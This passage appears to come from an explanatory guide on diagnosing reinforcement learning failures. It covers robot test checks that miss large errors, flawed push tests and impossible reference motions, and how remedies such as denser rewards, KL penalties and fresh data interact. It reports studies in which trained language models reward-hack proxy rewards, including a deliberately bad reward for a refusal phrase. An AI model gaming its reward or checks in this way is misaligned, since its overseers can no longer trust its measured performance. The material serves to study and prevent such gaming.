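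A curriculum that makes a task harder as the robot improves scored a leg lift by the average error over all joints and the whole movement. The lifting hip missed its target by 59°, but the average error stayed under 4° and the robot passed all seven checks. Bora recommends logging how often the robot fails such a check, since a check it never fails gives no information.

One measurement was also wrong because the test software reset all the robots together, so every push arrived at the same point in the stride. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2 metres per second knocked over 50%. Testing more robots would have made the result more precise without correcting the error. With random timing and averaged over four directions, the figures for walking robots were 3% and 47%.

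The last fault was in the reference movement the robot had to imitate. It put the centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so the robot could not follow it without falling. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration, but none produced a real one-legged stance. Leaning the supporting leg by 20° nearly removed the offset. An engineer who saw only the stalled training might have blamed credit assignment. The study used one training run in simulation, but checking whether a target is achievable takes little work in any project.

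### How remedies interact

Denser rewards make credit easier to assign, but each added reward is another proxy. Verma's agent needed extra rewards because it collapsed into pointless searching when trained on answer overlap alone, but summing the rewards created opportunities for hacking. Yao and colleagues rewarded models for citing visual evidence in their answers. When they checked the evidence by keyword, hacking rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at all four model sizes. When they used a language model as the checker on chart questions, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The study used the same language model to judge hacking, so some of the improvement may reflect agreement with that model rather than less hacking.

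Better credit assignment can also speed up gaming. Yao and colleagues tested a deliberately bad reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 point for anything else. Hacking occurred in 48–53% of answers with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. Yao and colleagues suggest that RLOO passes on the extreme reward more efficiently.

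Staying close to a reference policy limits gaming but preserves the reference policy's faults. If the January recommender already made viewers lose sleep in 10% of sessions, a KL penalty does nothing to lower that rate. An apparently honest reference model can also retain the knowledge that PRIME detects. Updating the reference during training doesn't solve this, and Verma warns that it weakens the constraint.

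Fresh data corrects for a shifted audience, but it does not correct a wrong measure such as watch time. Holdout users also keep watching when a video delays its reveal, so their watch times would favour the same videos. A better measure, however, does not bring back viewers who have left.

The order below follows from these interactions, not from an experiment comparing different orders. Engineers should make one change at a time and repeat the first test after each.

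1. **Fix bugs, the trusted measure and impossible targets.** This usually needs no new training, and every later decision depends on it.
2. **Return to the last good version or tighten the KL penalty.** This limits the harm quickly while slower repairs continue.
3. **Correct the score.** Engineers can close loopholes, add missing goals and gate secondary rewards. Doing this before improving credit avoids teaching the wrong goal more efficiently.
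4. **Collect fresh data.** Holdout users and randomised choices are the best sources. Data collected before the score is right may lack the answers that the new score needs.
5. **Improve credit assignment.** More samples and reruns come first because they add no new proxies, and step rewards come last. The exception is a model that almost never succeeds, for which Verma advises training on worked examples or giving partial credit before adding a gate.
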